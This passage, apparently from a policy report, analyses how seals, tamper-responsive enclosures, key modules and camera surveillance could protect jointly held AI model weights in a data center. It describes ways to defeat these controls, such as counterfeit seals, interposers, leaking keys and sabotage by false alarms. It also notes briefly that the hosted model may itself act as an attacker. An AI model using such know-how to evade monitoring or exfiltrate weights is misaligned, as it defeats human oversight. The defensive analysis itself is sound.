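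In 2006, the team asked 71 tamper-detection experts at a symposium to identify consumer packages that a college student on the team had tampered with by low-tech methods. The experts did no better than random guessing. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over those experts because they can compare a seal with its reference image, but only if they can trust the image and the seal reader.

This is why the procedure matters as much as the device. Johnston and Warner call this procedure the "use protocol". It covers how people make, buy, ship, store, install, inspect, remove and dispose of a seal, how they protect its data, and how they train the inspectors. An attacker could exploit any of these steps. In the joint data center, the host might bribe someone at the factory to make a duplicate, alter the reference photographs, tamper with the reader, or recruit an inspector. It could also use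 genuine parts from a discarded seal to make a counterfeit.

The choice of seal changes these risks. The members can check an FVPS in the field within minutes, so they could follow up while the evidence was fresh. But the seal reader has to be used in the host's building, and an altered reader could approve a counterfeit. To limit this risk, the other members could keep the readers in a room that only their staff enter, and occasionally send a few seals home for a laboratory check.

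Despite their team's attack times, Johnston and Warner say most of the attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures if the people who install and inspect the seals understand the weaknesses, look for the likely attacks and have hands-on training. Johnston and Garcia made the same point about small changes to a seal or its procedure. This is plausible, because an inspector who knows where a particular seal splits will look there. But the team does not report repeating the 244 tests against inspectors trained this way, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

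Training would probably be easier in a joint data center than in nuclear inspection, because the same staff would look at the same one or two seal types every day. The members could also hire a team to attack the seals regularly, without telling the inspectors which racks it had opened, and measure how many of the openings the inspectors catch. This would give the members a detection rate for their own building, which no published test can provide.

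### Seals with a secret to lose

Johnston and colleagues think conventional seals are fundamentally flawed because the evidence of opening has to survive until the inspector arrives, and in the meantime the intruder can erase it, hide it or fit a counterfeit seal. In their alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, the installer stores a secret that the seal destroys as soon as it detects entry. If the inspector finds that the secret is missing or wrong, somebody has been inside.

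Their prototype, the Time Trap, works like this inside a rack:

1. The installer loads a secret from which the device can calculate a different code for every minute. The installer's headquarters keeps a copy.
2. When the device detects that the rack is open, it displays the time and the code for that minute, and erases everything it would need to calculate later codes.
3. The inspector opens the rack and reads the display. If it shows the current time and headquarters confirms the code, nobody has opened the rack before.

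Suppose a technician secretly opens the rack at 2:10 on Tuesday morning and the inspector comes at 10:00 on Friday. The display will still show 2:10 on Tuesday. The technician could replace the device with a perfect copy, but the copy would have to show the right code for Friday at 10:00, and the information needed to calculate that code no longer exists in the building.

The codes also prove that somebody did the inspection, because an inspector who never went to the rack could not report the right one. The host's technician could open the rack and read out the time and code over an ordinary telephone line, since overhearing an old code doesn't help anyone predict the next.

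The parts for a Time Trap cost less than $8 in 2005, but Johnston and Warner list several unsolved problems. Batteries run out, an attacker may find a way past the sensors, and more sensitive sensors may produce more false alarms. If each device gave a false alarm once in three years, a building with a thousand would have almost one a day. The copies of the secrets at headquarters also need protection, because anyone who stole them could fake every seal. They also complained that nobody was interested in better seals.

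The EOSS already applies part of the idea. It keeps an ordinary log of when its fiber loop opened, but it erases its authentication keys if someone breaks into its housing. To falsify the log, a forger would first have to get those keys without triggering the erasure.

The same principle can turn a seal into an alarm. An intruder can often stop an ordinary alarm by blocking its signal. In the team's "Town Crier" method, the device instead sends a short "all OK" code at regular intervals, and only the defenders know which code is due. If the codes stop, the defenders treat the silence as an alarm. The members could receive these codes in their own capitals, and a host that cut the line would set off the alarm. They would have to decide how many missed codes to accept as a connection fault.

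### Checking only some of the racks

Inspectors who cannot check every seal usually check a random sample. Suppose that somebody has tampered with 10 of the 1,000 racks and inspectors choose 100 at random. The chance that all ten escape the sample is

(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35

so the inspectors have a 65 percent chance of checking at least one. That still assumes that they recognize tampering when they see it. If each check catches it only half the time, each tampered rack has about a 5 percent chance of giving the intruder away, and the overall chance falls to about 40 percent:

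1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The result depends heavily on how many racks the violation requires:

| Racks tampered with | Chance of checking at least one | Chance of detection if each check catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% |

Sampling therefore works well against violations that need many machines. If the host had to open 100 racks to retrain the model in secret, even mediocre inspectors would almost certainly notice. But a single rack can hold a complete copy of the weights, so a thief needs to open only one. To have a 95 percent chance of checking that rack, the inspectors would have to check 950 of the 1,000, which is nearly as much work as checking them all. Better seals don't solve this, because inspectors who check only 100 racks have a 10 percent chance of detecting the theft even if the seals are perfect.

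If inspectors check a new random sample of 100 racks every week, the chance that they have checked the opened rack passes 50 percent in the seventh week and 90 percent in the twenty-second. They can detect the opening only if the evidence is still there. If a technician opens the rack for a legitimate repair in the third week and somebody fits a new seal, the old evidence may be lost. The host can also choose when to open a rack, for example the day after an inspection, and it must not be able to predict which racks will be checked next. Even if inspectors eventually reach the right rack, the weights may have been taken long before.

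Nuclear inspectors have to economize in this way because around 280 of them cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The members of a joint project have only one building to monitor, so they could sensibly use electronic seals that report continuously from every rack, with random physical checks to find out whether anyone is spoofing the seals.

### Seals that rivals apply together

Seals are harder to use when the people fitting them may want to cheat. Johnston and colleagues describe how, when facility staff fit the seals and inspectors only watch, the staff can leave a seal slightly open or palm it and fit a different one. Johnston had already found in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (2001) that few seals seemed to be designed for disarmament, where this situation arises.

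Inspectors can't always be present, so the IAEA allows facility staff and national authorities to attach an EOSS themselves, as long as its inspectors verify the seal before anyone detaches it. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers letting operators also verify and remove seals at Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel. Casks will travel there about once a day for decades, and sending an inspector to apply, check and remove every seal would heavily burden the agency.

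A data center has the same problem with repairs, but an electronic seal's log would be much less reassuring there. Inspectors can compare the log with the host's declared repairs to find unreported openings. But the log does not show what a technician did inside, and an ordinary repair may be long enough to install an interposer, so a witness has to watch the declared repairs.

In the simplest form of joint sealing, each of the five members would attach its own seal to every rack. No member would have to trust another's seal, and an intruder would have to defeat all five. But the building would have 5,000 seals and five times as many accidental breaks as with one seal per rack. Any member could also break a seal and blame the host.

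Sharing one seal would be cheaper, but with a Time Trap, anyone who has the secret needed to check a code can also produce one. If all five members shared that secret, the host could fake the display, so the other four would each need a device with its own secret.

Public-key cryptography avoids this because the seal signs its reports with a private key that never leaves it, and everyone else checks the signatures with a public key that cannot be used to forge them. The IAEA's handbook cites this as one reason the agency's newer cameras are easy to share with other inspectorates or states. The "asymmetric" in the name of the agency's newest electronic seal presumably refers to the same technique. A signed log would also help with attribution, because all five members could verify the same record and the host could not dismiss it as another member's fabrication.

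The members would still need to trust whoever made the seal. The IAEA's experience suggests that this is manageable among partners. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the search for a successor to the metal cap seal and lists acceptability for joint use as an aim, alongside cost, security and usability. Rivals, however, would want to take the seals apart. Johnston and colleagues recommend several methods, including "choose or keep" and "keep the used parts". In the joint project, one member could supply more seals than the building needs, and the others could choose at random which to install and which to take home and dismantle. They could also keep every seal they remove and examine it later.

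Dismantling a sample of seals has the same weakness as sampling racks. If the supplier delivers 1,100 seals, one of them doctored, and the other members dismantle 100, they have a 9 percent chance of finding it. To address this, the members could put two seals on each rack, made by different members, neither of them the host. Opening a rack unnoticed would then require doctored seals from both suppliers on that rack, or a way to defeat whichever seal was genuine.

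## Tamper-responsive modules and enclosures

A tamper-responsive device senses an attack and immediately erases the secrets it holds, a step engineers call zeroization. Unlike a seal, it doesn't depend on a later inspection.

Suppose somebody drills through the cover of a server at night. If the cover is tamper-indicating, the hole remains and the inspector finds it at the next visit. A tamper-resistant cover, made of hardened steel for example, makes the drilling take an hour instead of two minutes. If the cover is tamper-responsive, the drill cuts a hidden wire and the device erases its key before the bit is through. One cover can have all three properties, but only tamper response protects a secret when nobody is close enough to intervene.

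### A key module from the outside in

The hardware security modules that would hold the members' key shares grew out of a 1970s idea for guarding bank PINs. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes one of the best-studied examples, the IBM 4758, a card that plugs into a server. An attacker working inward would meet these layers:

1. A block of hard resin.
2. A plastic sheet wrapped around the core, with four overlapping zigzag tracks that conduct electricity. Breaking a track triggers the erasure. The resin is chemically similar to the sheet, so someone cutting inward can hardly find the tracks, let alone connect a wire to them.
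3. Aluminum shielding, which blocks radio signals that could give away the keys.
4. The processor and the key memory. The memory needs power to keep its contents, so a battery has to supply it when the server is off.

Other sensors detect attacks that leave the tracks intact. Tech Monitor reported that the 4758 also erases its secrets when it senses radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold. Cold matters because chilled memory keeps its contents for a while after losing power, which could give an attacker time to read it. Some older modules had photocells to detect light entering an opened case.

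The battery is a weakness of the design. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues explain that a battery-backed circuit usually monitors the enclosure continuously, and that its drawbacks often discourage adoption. One alternative derives the key from the enclosure's electrical properties each time the device starts. Drilling changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce the key. This needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine.

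### What Level 4 means

The US standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. At Level 3, a module has to detect and respond to the opening of its covers and doors, according to the security evaluation company atsec (2019). At Level 4, the detection has to surround the whole module, so drilling through a side wall must trigger it too. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, the module should respond by immediately erasing all unprotected keys and similar secrets.

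The levels also differ in their requirements for abnormal temperatures and voltages. A Level 3 module needs either built-in protection or laboratory tests showing that such conditions do not compromise it. A Level 4 module must have the built-in protection and must also resist attackers who cause errors in its calculations. Both levels require any tamper-evident seal to carry a unique identifier (atsec, 2024), which makes it harder to swap the seal for another of the same model.

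Under the older versions of the standard, Anderson found a huge gap between Level 3 and Level 4, and experts could often attack Level 3 devices easily. The five members should therefore want Level 4 for their key shares.

An example is the IBM 4770-001, another plug-in card. *Certificate #4558*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives it Level 4 overall, and IBM (2023) claims that level in every applicable area of the standard. But the certificate is for the older FIPS 140-2. NIST had scheduled all such certificates to move to its historical list after September 21, 2026, and allowed their use in new systems only until then. The move does not make the hardware weaker, but members buying modules now would want a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

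### What certification leaves out

Anderson and his students spent about five years looking for weaknesses in the 4758 and never found a way through its hardware. But Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond discovered that a programmer with access to the host computer could make the card leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of permitted commands. The mesh and sensors did not detect this attack because it involved no physical tampering. In 2019, other researchers used a software flaw in a different manufacturer's module to install their own firmware and download all its secrets.

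Critics of the older standard complained that it did not cover such attacks. FIPS 140-3 added requirements on non-invasive attacks, such as inferring a key from a chip's power consumption, but certification under any standard cannot show that the owner has configured a module sensibly. If a member's module releases its key share to anyone who presents a valid attestation, a forged attestation that passes the check will release the share even from an intact Level 4 device.

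Certification is also weak evidence that an enclosure would withstand attacks by states. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four devices with the top rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. But the makers publish little about how the defenses work, and Petrie and Aarne thought states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. They found it hard to estimate what each attack would cost.

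Many older failures involved maintenance. The first modules erased their keys whenever someone opened the lid, even to change a battery, and bank staff then reloaded them. Later designs let engineers open the module without erasing the keys, so an engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. A guard stood by, but Anderson points out that guards could hardly judge what a specialist was doing to an unfamiliar machine. Banks also split their master keys between two or three people, as the joint project would split its key among states, but managers often gave the engineer all the parts to save themselves trouble.

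### Enlarging the enclosure

The module protects a key share of a few hundred bits. Once four members have voted to run the model, its two terabytes of weights are in accelerator memory, which no such module encloses. A tamper response at that stage requires a larger enclosure around an accelerator, a server or a whole rack.

The most detailed proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), described in Petrie and Aarne's report. It adds a small processor, which outsiders can audit, to monitor an accelerator and check its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the equipment from tampering. The processor accepts new rules only if a set number of parties have signed them, so a group of five members could require four signatures.

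Petrie and Aarne hold that a tamper-indicating enclosure is enough for verification, where the aim is to show that nobody could have tampered with a large number of devices unnoticed. To guarantee how an accelerator will be used in the future, the enclosure must also disable it permanently before an attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys.

Tamper-indicating enclosures may be enough against secret training runs, but not against theft from a single rack. To prevent data theft, Petrie and Aarne want the device to delete all data and keys when it detects tampering. They also want each accelerator to send frequent "all OK" signals, as in the Town Crier method, so that nobody unknowingly puts a compromised one back into service.

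### What exists so far

Very little of this is on the market. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with a tamper-indicating enclosure and estimate that adapting existing methods to AI accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. They suggest that defending against an open attack by a state could become a separate project, and that governments with classified knowledge might be better able to judge whether such a defense is feasible.

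*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites "Happel, 2026" for tamper-proof accelerator enclosures. The reference is to the website of TamperSec, a company that develops them, not to a technical paper. In a hiring post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that TamperSec's product prevents modifications to AI chips at nanometer scale. The post advertises for engineers to design and prototype sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests an approach similar to the mesh in a key module. There appear to be no public test results for the enclosures to support the company's claim.

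An anti-tamper radio could protect a whole computer. It sends radio waves through the inside of the case and measures how they arrive, and inserting a probe changes the pattern. This avoids wrapping a mesh around every part, but the waves have to reach every corner an attacker might use. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests of the prototype they cite used only metallic probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds that the original 2022 design did not account for attackers who manipulate the signal. An attacker might also build a copy of the case to practice on, which a host state could easily afford.

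The available documents on racks and rooms mostly set requirements. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks around systems that hold weights, protected cabling, and entrances with two sets of doors to stop one person from following another in. Shielding prevents equipment from leaking information by radio, but it does not detect someone drilling into the rack. The standard also calls for accelerators that decrypt data only inside themselves and stay secure under physical attack, which the current chips in the worked example do not do.

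The largest enclosure is the building itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system built from existing hardware that requires guards, access controls and inspections to be in place already. Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring all data cables leaving a data center, and also assume someone else has secured the site against hidden connections.

### Pipes, cables and repairs

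A key module can sit in a solid block of resin because it gives off little heat. Petrie and Aarne put the heat from one Nvidia B200 accelerator at up to 1,200 watts. For a rack of 72, the size of Nvidia's NVL72, that comes to

72 × 1,200 watts = 86,400 watts

from the accelerators alone. Air or liquid has to carry this heat out through the enclosure, and every opening is a possible way in. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio to detect changes in its shape. For liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. Then no coolant pipe would run from the outside to a chip. Both ideas are plausible, but they remain proposals.

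Network cables also have to cross the wall, and anyone outside can read unencrypted data that leaves through them. The flexHEG design would add a component to the data path to encrypt this traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of an H100's computing power. That is a practical overhead, and the encryption would protect the links between racks.

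Power supply is a bigger problem for the tamper response than for the wall. The host controls the electricity, so the enclosure needs its own battery to keep the sensors working during a power cut, and enough stored energy to finish the erasure.

Repairs are probably the hardest obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that each accelerator needs repair once in ten years. A rack of 72 would then need opening about seven times a year, and the building's 1,000 racks about 7,200 times, or 20 times a day. For each opening, somebody must switch off the tamper response, as the dishonest maintenance engineer used to do.

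Petrie and Aarne propose installing spare accelerators and leaving failed ones in place. On the same assumption, keeping a rack closed for three years would take about 22 spares for 72 working accelerators, or 30 percent more hardware. In a rack like the NVL72, spares can take over fairly simply, but in the grids that connect Google's TPU chips, a single failure disrupts the routing. Smaller enclosures make repairs less disruptive because technicians can replace one sealed unit without opening its neighbors, but these enclosures have to fit each model of accelerator much more closely.

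### A hundred false alarms a year

An enclosure that erases its secrets by mistake once in ten years sounds reliable. With one on every rack, the building would have

1,000 enclosures × 1 false alarm per 10 years = 100 false alarms a year

or about two a week. Reducing the rate to once in a hundred years would still leave ten a year. Enclosures around single accelerators would each have to be far more reliable:

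| False alarms per enclosure | 1,000 rack enclosures | 72,000 accelerator enclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 100 a year | 7,200 a year |
| Once in 100 years | 10 a year | 720 a year |

If each of the 1,000 racks runs its own copy of the model, losing one reduces capacity by 0.1 percent. But if the members vote to retrain the model on all the racks together, the higher rate interrupts training every three or four days, and the team has to restart from a saved copy.

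Designers can lower the false-alarm rate by making the sensors less sensitive, but then the sensors miss more attacks. Anderson calls temperature the worst source of trouble. Aircraft holds can get as cold as minus 40 degrees Celsius, and he has bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. Temperature should be less of a problem in a data center because the climate is controlled. But the arithmetic above holds only if false alarms are independent, and a failed cooling system could trip hundreds of enclosures within an hour.

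### What to erase

Erasing the file key protects the encrypted copies on the drives, but it does nothing about weights that an accelerator has already decrypted. The response therefore has to clear the accelerator's memory as well. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it and can move about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so overwriting everything once would take at least

80 GB ÷ 3,000 GB per second ≈ 0.03 seconds

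This is fast enough to finish before a drill breaks through, if the chip is still working and responds to the command. Cutting the power would be simpler but less safe, because modern memory can keep its contents for several seconds, and longer when cold. Future accelerators could avoid the problem by encrypting their memory, so that erasing one small key would make all of it unreadable. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take the equivalent of about 11 percent of an H100's computing power, unless the chip had dedicated circuits for it.

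The most drastic option is to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne discuss damaging it with excess voltage or building in one-time switches that stop it from working. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports eight trials with explosives on an older Nvidia GPU, about half of which destroyed the chip. The talk calls the approach suitable for immediate deployment, but leaves connecting the explosives to tamper sensors and certifying them for safe handling to future work.

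Joint control of the weights does not seem to require destroying the accelerators. Once the key and weights are gone, the host can use the accelerators to run other models, but not the joint one. Disabling them makes sense only if the agreement also limits what the host may do with the computing power. It would also make false alarms very expensive, since 100 a year would disable a tenth of the building's racks.

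### Who restores the key

After an erasure, somebody has to inspect the rack and give it a new key. The strictest rule would require four of the five members to approve each restoration. With 100 false alarms a year, they would vote about twice a week, nearly always because of a faulty sensor. They would soon start approving requests without reading them, much as the bank managers gave away their key parts.

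Restoring the key without first finding the cause of an alarm would be dangerous because an attacker may want it restored. A technician might set off the alarm while installing an interposer, and the theft can still succeed if the inspectors blame the sensor and reload the rack. They have to look for the cause inside the machine before they reset anything, and remove the machine from service if they can't explain the alarm.

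The members could give each rack its own key and let an on-site hardware security module replace a few keys each week without a new vote, once inspectors from two states other than the host had signed. Replacing more than a few would require the full vote. Member governments would not have to handle routine faults, but the module would hold enough to unlock the model by itself. The members would need to put it in their best enclosure and make it erase its contents if anyone tried to seize it.

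### Setting off the alarm on purpose

A sensitive tamper alarm could let one member stop the model from running, which its vote alone cannot do. A technician from a member that dislikes the project could bump or overheat racks until the training run failed. The host could trip the alarms throughout the building by turning off the cooling. It can always cut the power, but an apparent accident does it less political harm, and the damage would be permanent if the enclosures destroyed their chips.

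A saboteur can hide deliberate alarms among frequent false ones. If a building averages 100 false alarms a year and they occur independently, any total between about 80 and 120 is normal, so 15 deliberate alarms could easily go unnoticed. If the average is ten, the normal range is roughly 4 to 16, and another 15 would stand out. Lowering the false-alarm rate therefore helps with attribution as well as reliability.

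Sabotage is also less attractive if setting off an alarm causes little disruption. Each enclosure should erase only its own rack's secrets, and the members should be able to restore the rack within hours. They would also need a signed record, stored outside the enclosure, of which sensor responded and when. A broken track suggests that someone used a tool, whereas temperature alarms in twenty neighboring racks suggest a cooling problem. Without such records, a host that wants a copy of the weights could set off false alarms until the other members, tired of the interruptions, agreed to make the sensors less sensitive.

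### The copy nobody protected

The more often enclosures erase their contents, the more the members need backups. An unencrypted backup defeats every enclosure in the building, because a thief will take that copy instead of breaking into the racks. The copy could be a file saved during training, a disk that engineers used to test the model, or the original from which somebody made the encrypted version.

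Encrypted backups can safely be kept in several places, even on the host's territory, as long as the key is protected. But if the site manager keeps a spare key in an office safe for emergencies, the weights are only as secure as that safe. Anderson came across bank branches that kept the master keys for a cash machine on paper in the correspondence file, where any employee could look them up.

Petrie and Aarne describe a similar weakness in a scheme where tampering would erase the key to firmware that an accelerator needs, making the accelerator unusable. An attacker who obtained the firmware once could use it on every device, and a single disloyal employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

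The safest backup of the key is the set of shares, since any four can rebuild it. Each member might keep a second copy of its own share, because losing two of the five would leave too few to rebuild the key. The members would then have ten modules to guard instead of five, but a thief would still need shares from four different members.

Old hardware can also preserve secrets unintentionally. Anderson reports that one security module had held the same master keys for so many years that about 90 percent of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values when it was switched on. That was enough to recover the keys. Another researcher extracted data from flash memory after several erasures. The members would therefore have to treat every module, drive and accelerator that leaves the building as if it still held secrets, and destroy the parts that could have stored them.

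## Continuous surveillance and control of entry, repair and removal

A seal or enclosure stops protecting a rack when a technician opens the rack for a repair. Someone has to watch it until the technician closes it, and someone has to check what enters and leaves the building. Nuclear inspectors do this to preserve continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that begins when they verify an item. If the record has a gap, they have to verify the item again.

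### How nuclear inspectors keep the record

The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras running around the clock at nuclear facilities in 2021. Because of the cameras, inspectors do not have to attend long operations such as refueling a reactor, which can take weeks. The IAEA says it receives some of the data in real time and inspectors review the rest on site. An American Nuclear Society conference page lists 137 facilities under remote monitoring.

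The agency's newer cameras sit in tamper-indicating housings. They encrypt and authenticate their pictures, so a reviewer can tell if someone has altered one. Each camera stores its own pictures, so a broken cable delays them but does not destroy them. A separate recorder keeps a second copy, and backup power takes over if the electricity fails.

Inspectors who cannot reach an item can still use monitors to count it as it passes. Whitlock gives the example of Canadian-designed reactors that refuel while running. Inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives at the storage pool, so monitors built into the plant record each bundle on the way. In another case, the IAEA combined its own instruments with some it shared with the plant's operator. Sharing saves money, but it gives the operator a chance to interfere. In the worked example, the members could share cameras on the cooling equipment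 and keep separate ones for the racks and exits.

Richter (2008), in *Containment and Surveillance*, cautions that such measures only indicate a possible diversion. They complement material accountancy, in which inspectors measure the nuclear material and compare the total with the records. But he sees a larger role for them in highly automated plants. Nobody can count copies of the weights this way, so surveillance would matter more in a data center than in most nuclear plants.

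The record also depends on the host's continued cooperation. Global Issues' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021) reported that the IAEA's confidence in its continuity of knowledge in Iran was already declining.

### Forty minutes without a camera

If the cameras covering one row of 20 racks send no pictures between 2:00 and 2:40 a.m., the members' staff should first find out whether the cameras stopped recording or only stopped transmitting. If the pictures are still in the cameras' own storage and pass the authentication check, the surveillance record has no gap.

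If the cameras recorded nothing, the staff have to rely on the electronic seals, which log every opening, and the door records, which show who was in the hall. Even if the seals logged no opening, the staff still have to examine them and the surrounding panels, which takes about an hour for 20 racks at three minutes each. If they find no sign of tampering, the members can reasonably accept that nobody touched the machines.

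This is the main benefit of pairing a camera with a seal. If each is out of service 1 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, both are out together for

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.9 hours a year

or about 53 minutes, instead of 88 hours for a camera alone. But one power cut could disable both, so they need separate batteries and separate lines out of the building.

In the worst case, the seals also sent no data, or one of them logged an unexplained opening. Estimates for an interposer attack range from about 3 to 15 minutes, so an intruder would have had time to attack at least two machines and possibly a dozen. Inspectors would have to open all 20 racks and compare the memory slots and circuit boards with reference photographs.

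Inspectors who examine a server after a gap in surveillance would probably find an interposer that was still there, but they would not find one that an intruder had fitted, used to extract a key, and removed. Their examination therefore cannot establish that nobody read the server's secrets during the gap, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure fuel again after a similar gap.

The members could treat the 20 racks as compromised. They would revoke the processors' certificates, reset or replace the processors, and load new keys before using the machines again.

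Racks that reacted during the outage would be safer. If a rack lost both its camera and its seal signal for more than a minute, it could erase its keys and its copy of the weights. An intruder who needed three minutes would then find nothing to steal. The members would face more interruptions, however, because every loss of both signals would stop a row of racks.

### Watching, sampling and distrusting

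The difficulty of checking chips after the fact is central to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization concerned with risks from advanced AI. He considers rival states that have agreed on limits for AI and want to check each other's data centers. The owner of the building may cheat, and the inspectors may be spies. He divides the work of checking as follows:

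| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Watch continuously | Who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch; radio and sound coming from the servers; the cabling of the inspectors' sensors; the outer perimeter |
| Inspect by random sample | Optical and other analog parts that control where data can flow; whether the sensors work as specified; who made each device; seals |
| Never trust, even after inspection | Chips that the state relying on them did not make and assemble at home; software that is neither homemade nor formally verifiable |

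The rule in the last row exists because it is hard to prove that a chip has not been tampered with. Cankaya cites research in which a saboteur alters a chip's chemical doping during manufacture, without adding any circuits. The change is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. The rule would be very demanding in a five-member project. If the processors and accelerators are American, an American member might trust some of them, but the other members could trust none.

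He argues that seals, cameras and chip fingerprints are useful layers of defense, but that full assurance against a state with unknown capabilities is unlikely soon, "if ever". Such a state can also build a replica of the monitoring system and practice defeating it in private. So he assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards of diverse backgrounds will watch the equipment for as long as it runs. The published attacks on enclaves and seals support this judgment, since in nearly every case the attackers had the device on a bench with nobody watching.

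Cankaya is more optimistic about deterrence. A state that wants to stay hidden has to get past every layer each time it cheats, and it will hold back if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If inspectors have a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation, the penalty must be more than 2.5 times the gain to deter it. This works well for violations such as running forbidden workloads, because a cheat would have to repeat them and inspectors would get many chances to detect them. But a host that copies the weights needs to succeed only once. If it values a private copy of a frontier model more than it fears any available penalty, even certain detection will not deter it.

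He presents the design as a draft for others to correct, and he calls its threat model under-developed. He also leaves open how to respond to an anomaly that could be either cheating or a fault. The agreement collapses if every fault counts as a violation, but the host can cheat with little risk if it can dismiss every anomaly as a fault. He suggests measuring the normal faults in advance and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations. Before the 40-minute outage, the members would need to have written down who may open the racks and by when.

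### Cameras in a room full of secrets

Surveillance cameras can expose secrets. Their footage might show passwords on a screen, the network layout, or signs that a technician is unhappy, such as starting to arrive late. A camera supplied by another member could also contain a hidden transmitter. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bars remote-collaboration devices, including cameras and microphones, from the zones that hold protected information. A joint project would need an exception for fixed, wired surveillance cameras, because without them it would depend entirely on seals and human witnesses.

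Cankaya has designed a way for network monitors to prove what they recorded without revealing it. The members could apply the same steps to a camera:

1. The camera encrypts each picture and stores it inside the building. It also computes a hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the picture.
2. Only the hashes leave the building. The other members store them as they arrive.
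3. A passive optical splitter gives the host an identical copy of the outgoing signal. The host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the footage, to confirm that the camera is sending nothing else.
4. The host's equipment passes the signal on with randomized timing, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. A second splitter returns a copy to the camera's owner, who can check that the host has not changed the hashes.
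5. Later, the other members choose a period at random. The host has to produce pictures that match the stored hashes, and the members view them in a closed room on site. A missing picture counts as a failure.

The splitters are fused glass fibers with no circuits, so they are simple enough to check under a microscope. A rigged camera could still leak about one bit with each deliberate error, so Cankaya would set a limit on errors and investigate any excess.

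Hashes prove that nobody has changed a picture since the camera took it, but somebody could still fool the camera by holding a photograph of a quiet aisle in front of the lens. To make this harder, the members could place each camera in view of another. They could also put a small display in view that shows the changing codes of the Town Crier method, which somebody preparing a fake scene could not predict.

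Reviewing the footage is also a problem, because one camera for each of the building's 50 rows would produce 1,200 hours of it a day. The IAEA is turning to AI for its next generation of review software, which could pick out the few minutes when somebody approaches a rack. A joint data center should not use the jointly owned model for this review, because that model may be one of the attackers the cameras are meant to catch.

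### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Rival states have monitored the exits of each other's facilities before. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The treaty allowed American inspectors to watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors to watch those of a rocket-motor plant at Magna in Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors living near the site. The monitoring ran from 1988 to 2001, the full 13 years the treaty allowed.

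Votkinsk was hard to monitor because it still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. All vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through one gate, with one road and one railway line. Inspectors could weigh, measure and look inside vehicles. They could also X-ray missile canisters and have up to eight a year opened for inspection. But they had no right to roam the factory, so the Soviet Union could keep its production methods secret.

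The most serious dispute was over how the Americans would use the X-ray machine. During the dispute, in March 1990, the factory sent out several missiles that the Americans had not X-rayed. The inspectors could protest and report, but they could not stop a shipment. Washington knew about the missiles almost at once, and the two governments settled the matter by negotiation. Reporting and negotiation were good enough for missiles because a few unexamined canisters could not change the military balance overnight, but one unexamined package could hold an entire model's weights.

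Size is the other big difference. A missile stage is several meters long, so the inspectors could ignore every car, handbag and lunchbox that left the plant. A drive holding the weights could fit in a shoe, so gate inspectors at a data center would have to treat anything that can store data as a possible way to carry them out, including phones, watches, hearing aids and the electronics inside a power drill.

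A sensible rule would be that equipment can enter the site but not leave. Technicians would leave their belongings outside and change into clothing supplied by the site. Tools would stay inside, in a cabinet with an outline for each one, so that a missing tool is obvious. Exit scanners would then only have to detect whether a person is carrying any electronic device, which is much easier than working out what a permitted device contains.

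Inspectors at the Votkinsk gates only had to control what left, since nothing a Soviet worker carried in could turn an SS-25 into an SS-20. At a data center, incoming goods matter just as much, because someone could bring in an interposer. Exit checks could also miss an attestation key that someone inside had extracted and then memorized or written on paper, since a 256-bit key is only 64 hexadecimal characters long.

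### How often technicians open a rack

The amount of work at the gates depends mostly on repairs. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from NIST, describe hardware failures in the largest AI data centers as daily and sometimes hourly, but give no counts. Meta did publish counts for the training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. In 54 days, a cluster of 16,384 H100 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions, and faulty GPUs or GPU memory caused 220 of them:

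220 ÷ (16,384 GPUs × 54/365 years) ≈ 0.09 failures per GPU per year

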